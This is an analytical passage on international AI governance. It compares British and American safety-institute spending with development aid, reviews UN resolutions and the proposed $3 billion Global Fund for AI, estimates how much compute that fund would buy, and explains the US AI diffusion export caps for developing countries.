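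Paula Ingabire of Rwanda came closest to the later argument for compute. She said a new British-led development fund would help African countries become "producers, not just consumers, in the AI revolution". Kenya's minister, Eliud Owallo, said the fund would help ensure that developing countries "are not left behind". Both quotations come from the donors' press release, the UK government's *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), where ministers were unlikely to criticise the fund. Still, Rwanda's budget also shows its priorities. Condia reports that the country had earmarked about $76.5 million over five years for a national AI policy that covers skills, infrastructure, data and ethics.

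### Two institutes and a network

Both governments created safety institutes around the summit. Harris announced the American one on 1 November, according to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Sunak's government launched the British one at Bletchley Park. Their job was to give governments their own experts, so that officials would not have to rely on developers' claims about what a model could do.

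The British body, now the AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff. They test leading models before and after release, for example to see how much a model helps with a cyberattack, whether its safeguards hold, and whether it can copy itself or evade attempts to control it. The institute also funds outside research and gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. It says its funding is £66 million a year, and it has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

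The computing programme also serves other researchers, but the British government gave its safety researchers priority access, evidently because it thought they needed a lot of compute. Unlike testing, research on making models safer can need a lot, because researchers have to train and alter models to see what works. A developing country with the same ambitions would run short of compute much sooner than the safety-first case implies.

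The American institute, part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology, began with far less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024, roughly an eighth of what its British counterpart now receives each year. In August 2024 the American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

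At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments agreed to connect AI safety institutes, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were the EU and nine countries: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya was the only African member and did not yet have a dedicated institute. India, Brazil and China were not members. Some of the network's work was directly useful to poorer countries, such as a joint exercise in 2025 that tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. At the end of that year, the members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

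### What Britain spends on each priority

Britain also announced the development fund that Ingabire praised at Bletchley Park. It promised £38 million of an £80 million total, with Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation among the partners, to support "home-grown AI expertise and computing power in Africa". By April 2025 the British commitment had reached £53 million over five years, according to *AI for Development* (2025), the annual review by Britain's foreign and development ministry, the FCDO. That is £10.6 million a year, about a sixth of what the safety institute receives.

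The gap has probably widened. In October 2026 HM Treasury announced another £120 million for the institute (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the institute spent that evenly over four years, the ratio would be about nine to one. The comparison leaves out some British aid, because the FCDO has since started a second programme (*Launching AI for development science breakthroughs*). It also counts all the institute's work as domestic, although people in developing countries can download Inspect too.

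By the time of the review, the aid programme had established 12 research labs at public universities in 11 African countries. Canada alone funded two of the labs. The programme's researchers had also helped draft the African Union's AI strategy and six national ones. Its products had reached only 1,100 people in the reporting year, which the FCDO describes as mainly a set-up year. More recently, David Lammy announced support for four more start-ups at a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Responsible AI for Shared Prosperity*. The partners also launched an open call for work on African language technology.

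Very little of this money goes to compute. Computing power is not among the programme's five pillars, which are policy, data, skills, innovation and scaling up. The FCDO mentions one "new compute initiative", funded by the Gates Foundation and, before its restructuring, by USAID, the American aid agency. The six-to-one ratio therefore compares safety with development in general, and the ratio of safety spending to spending on compute for poor countries would be much higher. Britain funded both safety and compute at home but little of either abroad, so safety spending does not explain the lack of compute for poor countries. It found more than £1.5 billion for domestic computing, about 28 times its whole five-year commitment to AI for development.

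### The refusals in Paris and the new names

France hosted the next full summit in February 2025 and shifted the focus from safety to action. About 60 countries signed its closing *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, whose first listed priority was making AI accessible to reduce digital divides. China, India, Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

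The United States and United Kingdom had nearly opposite reasons for not signing. Vice President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on the harder questions of national security. Neither government publicly objected to the line on access, but the first summit statement to put access at the top now lacked the support of the two countries that had led on safety.

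Three days after the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which the UK government (2025) called a "reset". The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and new partners in the interior ministry and military research, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Its work on dangerous capabilities continued much as before, but ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In 2023 the hosts at Bletchley Park had promised that it would explore all the risks, "from social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. A Nigerian bank customer whom a biased credit model turns away lost more from the dropped focus on bias than from the new name.

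The United States changed its policy more than the United Kingdom did. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, and within days he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and said standards would no longer hold innovators back. The center kept voluntary testing for cyber and weapons risks and began evaluating foreign systems, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

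In July 2025 the White House published a plan for winning the AI race and a programme to export complete packages of American chips, models and software. The programme made the United States a more willing supplier of compute to countries that could pay, subject to its controls on chips and models. The same government had broken up USAID, whose digital chief had spoken of a "moral obligation" to underserved communities at the launch of the Bletchley fund, so countries that had hoped for grants had lost a donor.

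### London and Washington in late 2026

Burnham has moved Britain back towards Sunak's position, and in some respects beyond it. In September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that AI would be at the centre of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which comprises 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported that he wanted common principles to secure the transparency and access governments need to prepare for the risks. "Access" here most likely means access to developers' models, not the access to chips that Bangladesh requested in Geneva. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report that he was offering Britain as an honest broker.

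On 30 November he said what he wants from a "Manchester Compact". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should have reason to trust that AI is a force for good. He wanted to move quickly because AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and promised that it would publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

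For developing countries, that offer of expertise is the most useful part. It could give them the evaluators that Aneja asked for in Geneva, if the institute has enough staff to spare. None of the four guardrails deals with compute or with money for capacity. India, Brazil and Indonesia are members of the G20, as is the African Union, which represents countries that have never tested a frontier model. These members may well ask for better access to compute in return for their agreement, and Burnham's proposal so far contains little that he could offer them.

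Britain has not bound its own developers by law either. It will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Several participants at Bletchley Park had already said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. It is harder for Britain to ask other governments for firm rules on testing while its own testing depends on the companies' consent.

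British ministers have also begun to talk about compute much as Algeria's minister did. When the Treasury announced money for chip design in Edinburgh along with the increase for the institute, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." Algeria's concern about dependence on foreign suppliers is hard to dismiss when a country with Britain's wealth, compute and access to models shares it.

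By contrast, the United States used its own G20 presidency in 2026 to promote innovation. Ministers met for two days in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and ended with a consensus statement (U.S. Department of Commerce, *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement*, 2026). They agreed on principles for emerging technologies that aim to speed up innovation, investment and growth (IANS, *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles*, 2026). The Council for Innovation Promotion (2026), an American group that lobbies for strong patents and copyright, thanked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for recognising "the very real costs of delaying or foregoing innovation" alongside the risks.

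The Group of 77 also worries about what countries lose by going without AI, but it wants public money and fair terms for countries that companies pass over, while the United States wants governments not to hinder companies that sell AI. As a G20 member, Britain presumably accepted the Chapel Hill text, so Burnham will be asking ministers who have just endorsed speed to agree on limits. The United States still has some interest in dangerous models. In June 2026 it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. But it treats such models mainly as a national security matter, which it prefers to handle alone.

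"The safety focus of the UK and US" is therefore still a fair description of Britain, if "safety" means the security and control of frontier AI and excludes most everyday harms. It fits the United States under Biden but has been out of date since early 2025. Developing countries now need a different approach to each. They can ask Britain for training, test results and some compute in return for backing the Compact, while negotiations with the United States are mostly about price and the conditions of sale.

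## United Nations texts on AI capacity and the proposed Global Fund for AI

Developing countries have little to offer the British or US government in exchange for compute, but they hold well over half of the 193 seats in the UN General Assembly. They can therefore get most of what they want into a resolution, but they can't make anyone act on it because the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. Since 2024 these texts have become more specific about computing power, but the money to pay for it has not yet been provided.

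### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265, 2024). The draft initially had 55 sponsors, including Britain, Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Zambia. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024. By then 123 countries had co-sponsored it, including China, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

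The resolution calls on governments to help developing countries in seven ways, one of which includes strengthening their ability to "harness data and compute resources". This is a weak request, since the clause is about creating favourable conditions for innovation and does not require anyone to supply chips. Still, the Bletchley Declaration, issued less than five months earlier, did not mention compute.

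The resolution is much more detailed on safety. It encourages governments to take 17 kinds of measures, such as testing systems before release, letting users and outsiders report flaws and incidents, and labelling AI-generated content. It also calls on them to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. According to the United Nations, the American representative spoke of existential challenges when introducing the text, but the resolution's list of risks covers discrimination, false information, accidents and malicious use, not loss of control. This is closer to the broad idea of safety in Kamala Harris's London speech than to Rishi Sunak's concern with the most advanced models.

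The UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on 1 July 2024, also without a vote. It had more than 140 sponsors and American support. *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), or resolution 78/311, calls for training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres and the transfer of technology "on mutually agreed terms". It does not mention compute. It calls for wider access to "infrastructure, knowledge and skills", but in a sentence about digital connectivity, so "infrastructure" seems to mean cables rather than GPUs. It repeats the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" and calls on governments to act against bias, but it has no list of measures comparable to the one in the American resolution.

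The Chinese resolution on capacity does not mention compute, although the American one on safety does, possibly because China had a different obstacle in mind. Its resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". ABC News reported that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told reporters that American curbs on investment in Chinese AI and chips did not foster such an environment. China had money and wanted fewer restrictions. Lesotho might still be unable to afford a data centre even if it could buy chips without discrimination.

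Most governments saw no need to choose between the two texts, and Fu called them complementary. Zambia was among the first sponsors of the American resolution and later co-hosted a meeting on AI capacity with China (UN Web TV, *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*). Both resolutions leave out military AI, which made agreement easier.

### The Global Digital Compact and the 2025 mandate

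In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology, by consensus. It committed governments to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Governments also asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building, according to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*. Limiting the request to voluntary options ruled out a compulsory charge on member states or technology companies.

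Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up the Panel and the Dialogue in August 2025. It asks the Dialogue to discuss, among other things, how to "build capacity in high-performance computing and related skills in developing countries". This is clearer than anything in the two resolutions of 2024. But the Dialogue can only discuss the gap, and should do so "with a view to leveraging existing" mechanisms. The UN also has to run both bodies within its existing resources. Camelli and de Mooij (2026) point out in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the process therefore relies on voluntary contributions, even though it is partly meant to help governments that are short of money.

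The second session, in 2027, matters more than the first because its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. These will feed into a review of the Compact later that year, when the Assembly may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. A coalition that wants firmer language on compute will have to negotiate for it there, and other governments can ask for something on safety in return.

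Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, worries that the review will only check progress on the Compact's own paragraphs and ignore the clubs and agreements that have formed around it. He works for the UN's own university, so one would expect him to favour a wide review. He also makes the more practical point that some ministries lack the staff to form a position or the budget to send anyone. A modest grant for travel and technical advice might help them more in 2027 than another reference to computing.

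### The American vote on the Scientific Panel

The United States did not block resolution 79/325, which passed without a vote, according to UN General Assembly records. But in February 2026 it requested a recorded vote on appointing the Panel's 40 members and lost by 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation called the Panel an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China (The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*).

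The vote was about who should assess AI, not about compute for poor countries, but it still affects those countries. A government with no testers of its own can read the Panel's reports for free, which probably makes them the cheapest safety research available to it. China supported the Panel but urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", so neither the United States nor China, the two countries with the most compute, wanted a body devoted mainly to risk.

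According to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the United States still sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to Geneva in July, although some observers thought the country was absent. Strickland spoke about adoption and economic growth.

### What China has offered through its new organisation

Ten days after the Geneva meeting, China hosted governments in Shanghai for its annual World AI Conference. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Schoemaker describes the organization as a body for cooperation that does not make rules. Guterres warned at the conference's opening that AI could widen inequality if countries did not cooperate (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)), so the UN evidently does not consider the conference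 hostile.

Chen (2026) reports in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* that China is offering the Global South training, infrastructure and a larger say in governance. Some guests at the summit wanted rules to come later. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, said that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning" and that countries first had to be able to take part in the AI economy. He added that Mongolia was ready to develop AI with China and others.

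It is much less clear how much compute is on offer. China's main planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including "intelligent computing" and security governance. Tanner and colleagues' account gives only headings for these areas, with no number of chips, sum of money or list of recipients. Chen's reference to infrastructure is just as general. A finance minister can't rely on the plan until China adds quantities and dates.

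China also may not send much compute abroad, because it has far less than the United States and its own companies want more. Every GPU it exports leaves one fewer at home. It gives up much less by sharing training courses and open-weight models, since a model that a Kenyan developer downloads is still available to everyone in China. China will probably share courses and models more freely than chips.

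The plan at least covers both security and computing. At a UN technology summit in Geneva that July, a Chinese government research academy also launched an initiative to pool tests and benchmarks for large models. If developing countries can participate rather than just observe, this could give them some of the testing experience that the smaller group at Bletchley Park kept largely among rich countries.

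The United States launched its own group, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips, AI and minerals. It had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Costa Rica and El Salvador joined that month, shortly before their representatives helped lead the discussions in Geneva. The group's first call offered projects $1 million to $50 million each for a system that tracks shipments. The system may speed up deliveries, but the funding doesn't pay for chips.

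Schoemaker calls such arrangements "queues" for states that have nothing to trade, and says they offer "dependency with better access". That seems right for the poorest countries, though some of them have more to trade than he suggests. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Prime Minister Judith Suminwa Tuluka of the Democratic Republic of Congo linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including her country's cobalt (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). South Africa's foreign minister made a similar connection. Countries that supply minerals can ask for something in return instead of waiting on a donor's goodwill.

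### What the Global Fund for AI would pay for

The main UN proposal for countries without such leverage is the Global Fund for AI. The High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Guterres convened in 2023, proposed it in its final report in September 2024. The group found that no existing global fund had the scale or mandate to meet the need. It wanted a new one to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning that every country would have a minimum level of AI capacity, however far the leading countries advanced.

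The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025) sets out the details of the proposed Global Fund for AI. It sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" at tier 0 to "AI developers" at tier 4. The fund would concentrate on tiers 0 and 1, where private investors see little profit. Most countries in these tiers are probably least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. An initial $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years.

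A country at tier 1 has basic computing equipment in a university or government office, a few pilot projects in fields such as health or farming, and a small group of specialists. To reach this tier, a country needs skills, compute, data and models that it can reuse, as well as a national strategy and partners abroad. The Secretary-General suggests "minimal local compute capacity" plus cloud services. This is sensible for a country with unreliable electricity, but it is far less than the enormous computing power that Bangladesh's delegate associated with frontier AI.

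Much of the fund's money might not go to compute. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy, and a ministry that doesn't yet know what it wants AI for would be unwise to start by buying GPUs. The UN Secretary-General also considers skills, data and compute interdependent, and most of the speakers in Geneva agreed.

Guterres argues that a basic technical capacity would help officials write better laws and contribute to talks on standards, so he treats compute as something governance depends on. But he doesn't list testing AI models among the things the fund would buy. A country could receive a small cluster, a training course and a strategy, and still have nobody whose job is to check whether a hospital's AI system works in the local language. Adding two or three evaluators for each country would cost very little, and might make the fund easier to support for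 donors who care mainly about safety.

### Where the money might come from

Voluntary contributions from governments and foundations would provide the fund's core financing. The UN Secretary-General also lists several less common sources.

One idea is for large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Because these rates are so low, the companies would need to handle $6 trillion in transactions to raise $3 billion at the higher rate, and $30 trillion at the lower rate. The report cites a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006. That charge has been a success, but it took nearly two decades to raise less than the $3 billion Guterres wants for AI. Companies could also stop their donations at any time.

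Another idea is to borrow against future aid. Since the 2000s, donors have made legally binding pledges over 10 to 20 years to Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poor countries. The World Bank sells bonds against those pledges so that Gavi gets the money at once, and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. The Secretary-General thinks such bonds would suit data centres. They might suit the buildings and power lines, which last for decades. They suit chips badly because, while a vaccine often protects a child for many years, a donor that signed up for 15 years would still be paying for chips long after the recipient had scrapped them.

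Creditors could also cancel a country's debt if the country invested the same amount in AI. The creditor would give up the repayments but provide no new cash. The debtor would have to spend money on AI that it might rather spend on schools, so this helps most where the government already wanted to invest in AI.

### Support without pledges

Guterres chose the top of his range in a speech in New Delhi in February 2026. "Our target is 3 billion US dollars," he said, and he called this less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). The comparison holds only for the handful of companies with annual revenue above $300 billion. UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported the same sum.

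Most of the governments that have publicly supported the fund would receive money from it. Bangladesh backed it in Geneva, where Botswana's minister also asked the Dialogue to propose a fund. DR Congo's prime minister supported it at the General Assembly in September. Jahangir and Hendrix summarise speeches by 11 governments and describe only hers as supporting it. Two obvious potential donors had their own plans. South Korea proposed a Global AI Hub, and Japan wants to host an AI summit.

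In September 2026, Schoemaker still called the fund "proposed". None of these accounts records a pledge from a government, foundation or company. The UN has made more progress with a network of capacity-building centres, for which more than twenty countries have nominated sites. The network is useful, but centres without a compute budget will mostly offer courses.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to find the fund's donors. In November, at an AI safety summit that Barbados hosted with the UN in Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a common framework for managing AI risks (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). Barbados, which chose to host this meeting on safety, is one of the small island states that the fund is particularly meant to help.

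Other institutions have started without the Global Fund. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme began implementing their AI 10 Billion Initiative in October 2026, starting with five countries. If it raises close to the sum in its name, it will be more than three times the size of the Global Fund. Large announcements deserve some caution, though. The UN Secretary-General noted in 2025 that several had no clear source of money, and that a planned African fund of $60 billion would still not cover 48 vulnerable states in other regions.

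### How much compute $3 billion would buy

The usual unit for rented compute is the GPU-hour, or one chip for one hour. Prices vary with the chip, the length of the contract and market conditions. At $3 an hour, a round figure for a modern data-centre GPU, the whole $3 billion would buy a billion GPU-hours. At $2 it would buy 1.5 billion, and at $6 half a billion.

A billion GPU-hours is about 114,000 GPUs running continuously for a year, or 28,500 for four years. The UN counts 92 countries as especially vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands. If the fund spent all its money on compute and shared it equally among them, each would get about 310 GPUs for four years. But the fund also has to pay for skills, data and strategies, and if only a quarter of the money went to compute, each country would get about 78.

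For many of these countries, 78 modern GPUs would be a big improvement. A university could adapt open-weight models to local languages, and a ministry could test a medical model thoroughly before buying it. But 78 GPUs are too few to train a competitive frontier model, and even all 28,500 together would not be enough for long, because Pilz and colleagues expect the leading machine of 2030 to contain two million chips. The fund could make most recipients competent users and testers of AI, which is roughly what Guterres promised, but it would not change who builds the leading models.

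The proposed $3 billion is also small by the industry's standards. UNCTAD's acting head expected the world to spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, or $3 billion about every 33 hours. A single company spending $100 billion a year on data centres, a figure on the order of what the largest American firms now spend, would spend $3 billion in about 11 days. Britain's public computing programme for its own researchers costs more than £1.5 billion, roughly two-thirds as much as the fund Guterres wants for all the poorest countries.

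These comparisons show that the fund is affordable and that donors could pay for it in full without taking a noticeable amount from safety research. The fund lacks the money because nobody is required to contribute.

### Buying together, as with vaccines

Three billion dollars might buy more compute if poor countries could get it below market prices. Fabro Steibel, who runs the Brazilian research group ITS Rio, proposed a "Gavi for AI" at a session in June 2025 (Digital Watch, *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*, 2025). By his figures, Brazil has 1% of the world's data centres and 0.2% of its computing power. He thought every country needs access to compute, but not necessarily its own.

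Steibel describes Gavi as dividing the work among three groups. One collects and accounts for the money, another decides on technical grounds what to buy, and a third decides how to share it out. For compute, the second group might choose between types of chip and cloud contract, and the third would weigh a weather service in Malawi against a language laboratory in Peru.

The other speakers were friendly but raised difficulties. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI said that unequal access was only part of the problem, because "everyone needs more". OpenAI competes for the same chips, but she was right about the shortage. Alisson O'Beirne, a Canadian official, thought countries would have more bargaining power together than alone. She also warned that access isn't enough if the tools don't suit the people who use them.

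The comparison with vaccines is weakest on bargaining power. Steibel said Gavi accounts for more than a third of the vaccines bought worldwide each year, so manufacturers have to take it seriously. A Gavi for AI that spent all of Guterres's $3 billion in a single year would account for less than 0.4% of spending on AI infrastructure. Chip makers already have more orders than they can fill, so they have no reason to offer it a discount, and its promise to buy would do little to expand supply.

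Joint buying could still help governments that rent compute. Twenty small governments that negotiate one cloud contract could share a lawyer and a technical team, insist on keeping control of their data, and pass unused hours to each other. This would save them from some bad deals, even if the price per hour hardly fell.

At the same session, O'Beirne announced that Canada's development research agency and Britain's foreign ministry were working on a similar but small project, an "equal compute network" with a commitment of $10 million. If all of that went on renting GPUs at $3 an hour each, it would pay for about 380 GPUs for one year.

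### A joint laboratory

The phrase "CERN for AI" alludes to the physics laboratory near Geneva where governments share accelerators that few of them could afford alone. People use it for two different plans. In one, governments jointly build frontier models in a public institution. In the other, they share computing facilities open to researchers from all member countries.

The first would cost far more than the money under discussion. The hardware for the leading machine of 2030 may cost $200 billion, and Guterres's fund would cover 1.5% of that. The members would also have to decide what to do with the resulting model. CERN's physicists can publish what they find, but some governments would not want a model that could help with cyberattacks released publicly. Developing countries might finance a laboratory whose larger members then refused to give them the weights.

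The second is much more realistic, and it is close to the "global public compute" that two civil society networks requested in Geneva. Camelli and de Mooij propose regional hubs, shared access to compute, data in many languages, and a voluntary trust fund or credit system. Their roadmap also includes a common system for testing frontier models, so that governments would negotiate about risks and benefits together. This seems to me less likely to fail than separate talks, because a country that is indifferent to one subject may care a good deal about the other.

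A shared facility would also directly support safety research. Researchers in Accra or Dhaka could retrain and alter open-weight models to test which safeguards still work, which a subscription to a finished model doesn't allow. Most countries wouldn't need to host a hub, because people can use compute remotely. But the host's laws would apply to everyone's data, so several regional hubs are probably easier to agree on than one, even if they cost more to run.

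### Cloud credits

Compute credits are the quickest option because recipients can start within days. A company gives a university or ministry an allowance of free or cheap computing on the company's machines. The UN Secretary-General suggests a matching service in which companies would supply credits or training at low cost, and in return would gain access to new markets and a chance to find skilled workers there. Recipients would request what they need, in line with their national strategies.

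Donated computing credits may be all a country needs for a project with a clear end, such as testing one model or adapting it to a local language. They are a poor basis for a hospital system that has to run for years, because by the time they expire, the hospital is tied to one provider and starts paying the normal price. A company can also value its donation at list price, even when the machines would otherwise have been idle, which makes the donation look larger than it is.

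Algeria's objection to dependency applies more to this plan than to any of the others. The fund could reduce the problem by buying credits from several providers and requiring that users can move their work between them. But it would need cash to do this, and donors like credits largely because they can provide them instead of cash.

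## American export rules for AI chips and models

Almost every advanced chip that a Global Fund for AI could buy or rent would be an American design, and the American government decides where such chips may go. It has kept the best ones from China since 2022. In January 2025, the Biden administration also set limits for most of the rest of the world. The Trump administration abandoned them that May, before exporters had to comply. The limits still matter because they specified how much AI computing power the American government was willing to let a developing country buy.

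### Three groups of countries and one cap

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, limits the spread, or "diffusion", of advanced chips and models across borders. Exporters would need a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country, and officials would judge each application by the destination, the quantity and the buyer's security.

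Eighteen allies, none of them in the Group of 77, got the most lenient treatment. They included Australia, Canada, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Officials would normally approve sales to them, the law firm Perkins Coie explained in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

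At the other extreme, officials would normally refuse licences for Macau and for countries under an American arms embargo. The main targets were China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the embargo list also covers the Democratic Republic of Congo, Haiti, Somalia and South Sudan. The United States had put those four on the list because of wars and abuses, not concerns about advanced AI.

About 120 countries in between faced a cap. This middle group included Kenya, Bangladesh, India and Brazil, but also Switzerland, Singapore and Poland. Once exporters had used up a country's allocation, officials would normally refuse further licences.

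Officials measured allocations in "total processing performance" (TPP) instead of number of chips. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Including the bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it handles shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

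Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027. That is enough for about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each, or about 22,000 of the newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000. Waiting for better chips would lower the price a country paid for computing but wouldn't increase the total amount it could receive.

Every country in the group had the same cap, which came to one H100 for about every 46 people in Lesotho and one for about every 29,000 in India.

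### Small orders and approved operators

Buyers had several ways around the cap. For example, exporters could send any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). These orders did not count towards the national total.

Companies that ran data centres could also apply for approved status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that an approved company would get its own allocation, separate from the host country's. An American cloud company with this status could therefore have built a data centre in Kenya without using any of Kenya's allocation of 50,000 chips. Companies from the middle group could apply too, but separately for each country. Applicants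 had to meet the security standard that the American government sets for its most sensitive unclassified data, and officials would also check their owners, staff and suppliers. These requirements would have been easy for Microsoft to meet but probably too demanding for a university in Dhaka.

Governments could double their country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) lists three aims for the rule: gaining this kind of leverage over other governments, controlling the technology, and promoting American products.

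The Commerce Department also restricted the weights of the most advanced closed models and would normally refuse to let companies from outside the allied group obtain them. Developers could still publish open weights, so a Kenyan researcher could have downloaded an open American model but would have had little chance of hosting a leading closed one.

### Reasons for the limits

The Commerce Department's main worry was that chips would reach China through other countries. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips in places the controls didn't cover. It wanted to require a licence for every destination because, if officials watched only one country, such as Malaysia, smugglers could move to another, such as Thailand.

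The American government also wanted the largest clusters, and the models trained on them, to stay in places with a low risk of theft or misuse. Officials feared that advanced models would help people without expert training make chemical or biological weapons, and would support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. This reasoning was close to that at the Bletchley Park summit, but the export rules controlled who could own the machines and made little use of testing. They did not require a company to get an export licence to train a dangerous model within the United States.

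The same document makes a good case for sharing compute: the world could not realise AI's full benefits unless trusted organisations abroad could get "large quantities" of chips or the models themselves. Its examples included health care, climate modelling and personal tutors, and delegates from developing countries gave similar ones in Geneva the following year. The dispute was over which organisations Washington would trust and how it would decide.

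The diversion argument justifies checking buyers, but it gives much less support to a flat national cap, since 60,000 chips in a well-guarded university network may be less dangerous than 50,000 in the wrong hands. The cap is easier to defend as a way to keep frontier training in the United States. By a widely repeated outside estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip with a total processing performance of about 5,000. That cluster would use less than a sixth of one country's allocation. The cap therefore left a country enough chips to train a model like GPT-4, which had led the world two years earlier, but not enough to compete with the leading developers of 2027.

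### Objections from the middle group

Some of the loudest protests came from Europe. The rule divided the European Union's single market, since only 10 of the 27 members were among the 18 allies. The European Commission objected that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and Poland's government also protested. Trump's Commerce Department later agreed that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

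Much of the complaint was about status. Poland is in NATO and Ireland is not, yet the rule ranked Poland lower, though it had done nothing in particular to warrant this. To India and Brazil, the grouping suggested that Washington saw them less as partners than as countries through which technology might leak to China. The Group of 77 had this kind of ranking at least partly in mind when it objected in May 2026 to restrictions on the flow of technology, though it did not name the rule.

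American critics also objected that customers turned away would buy from China. The Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba already market "AI in a box", which combines Huawei chips, Alibaba's cloud and ready-made models for countries with little technical expertise, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). The risk was real for models and cloud services but weaker for large numbers of chips, because China was short of chips itself.

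### Caps or money

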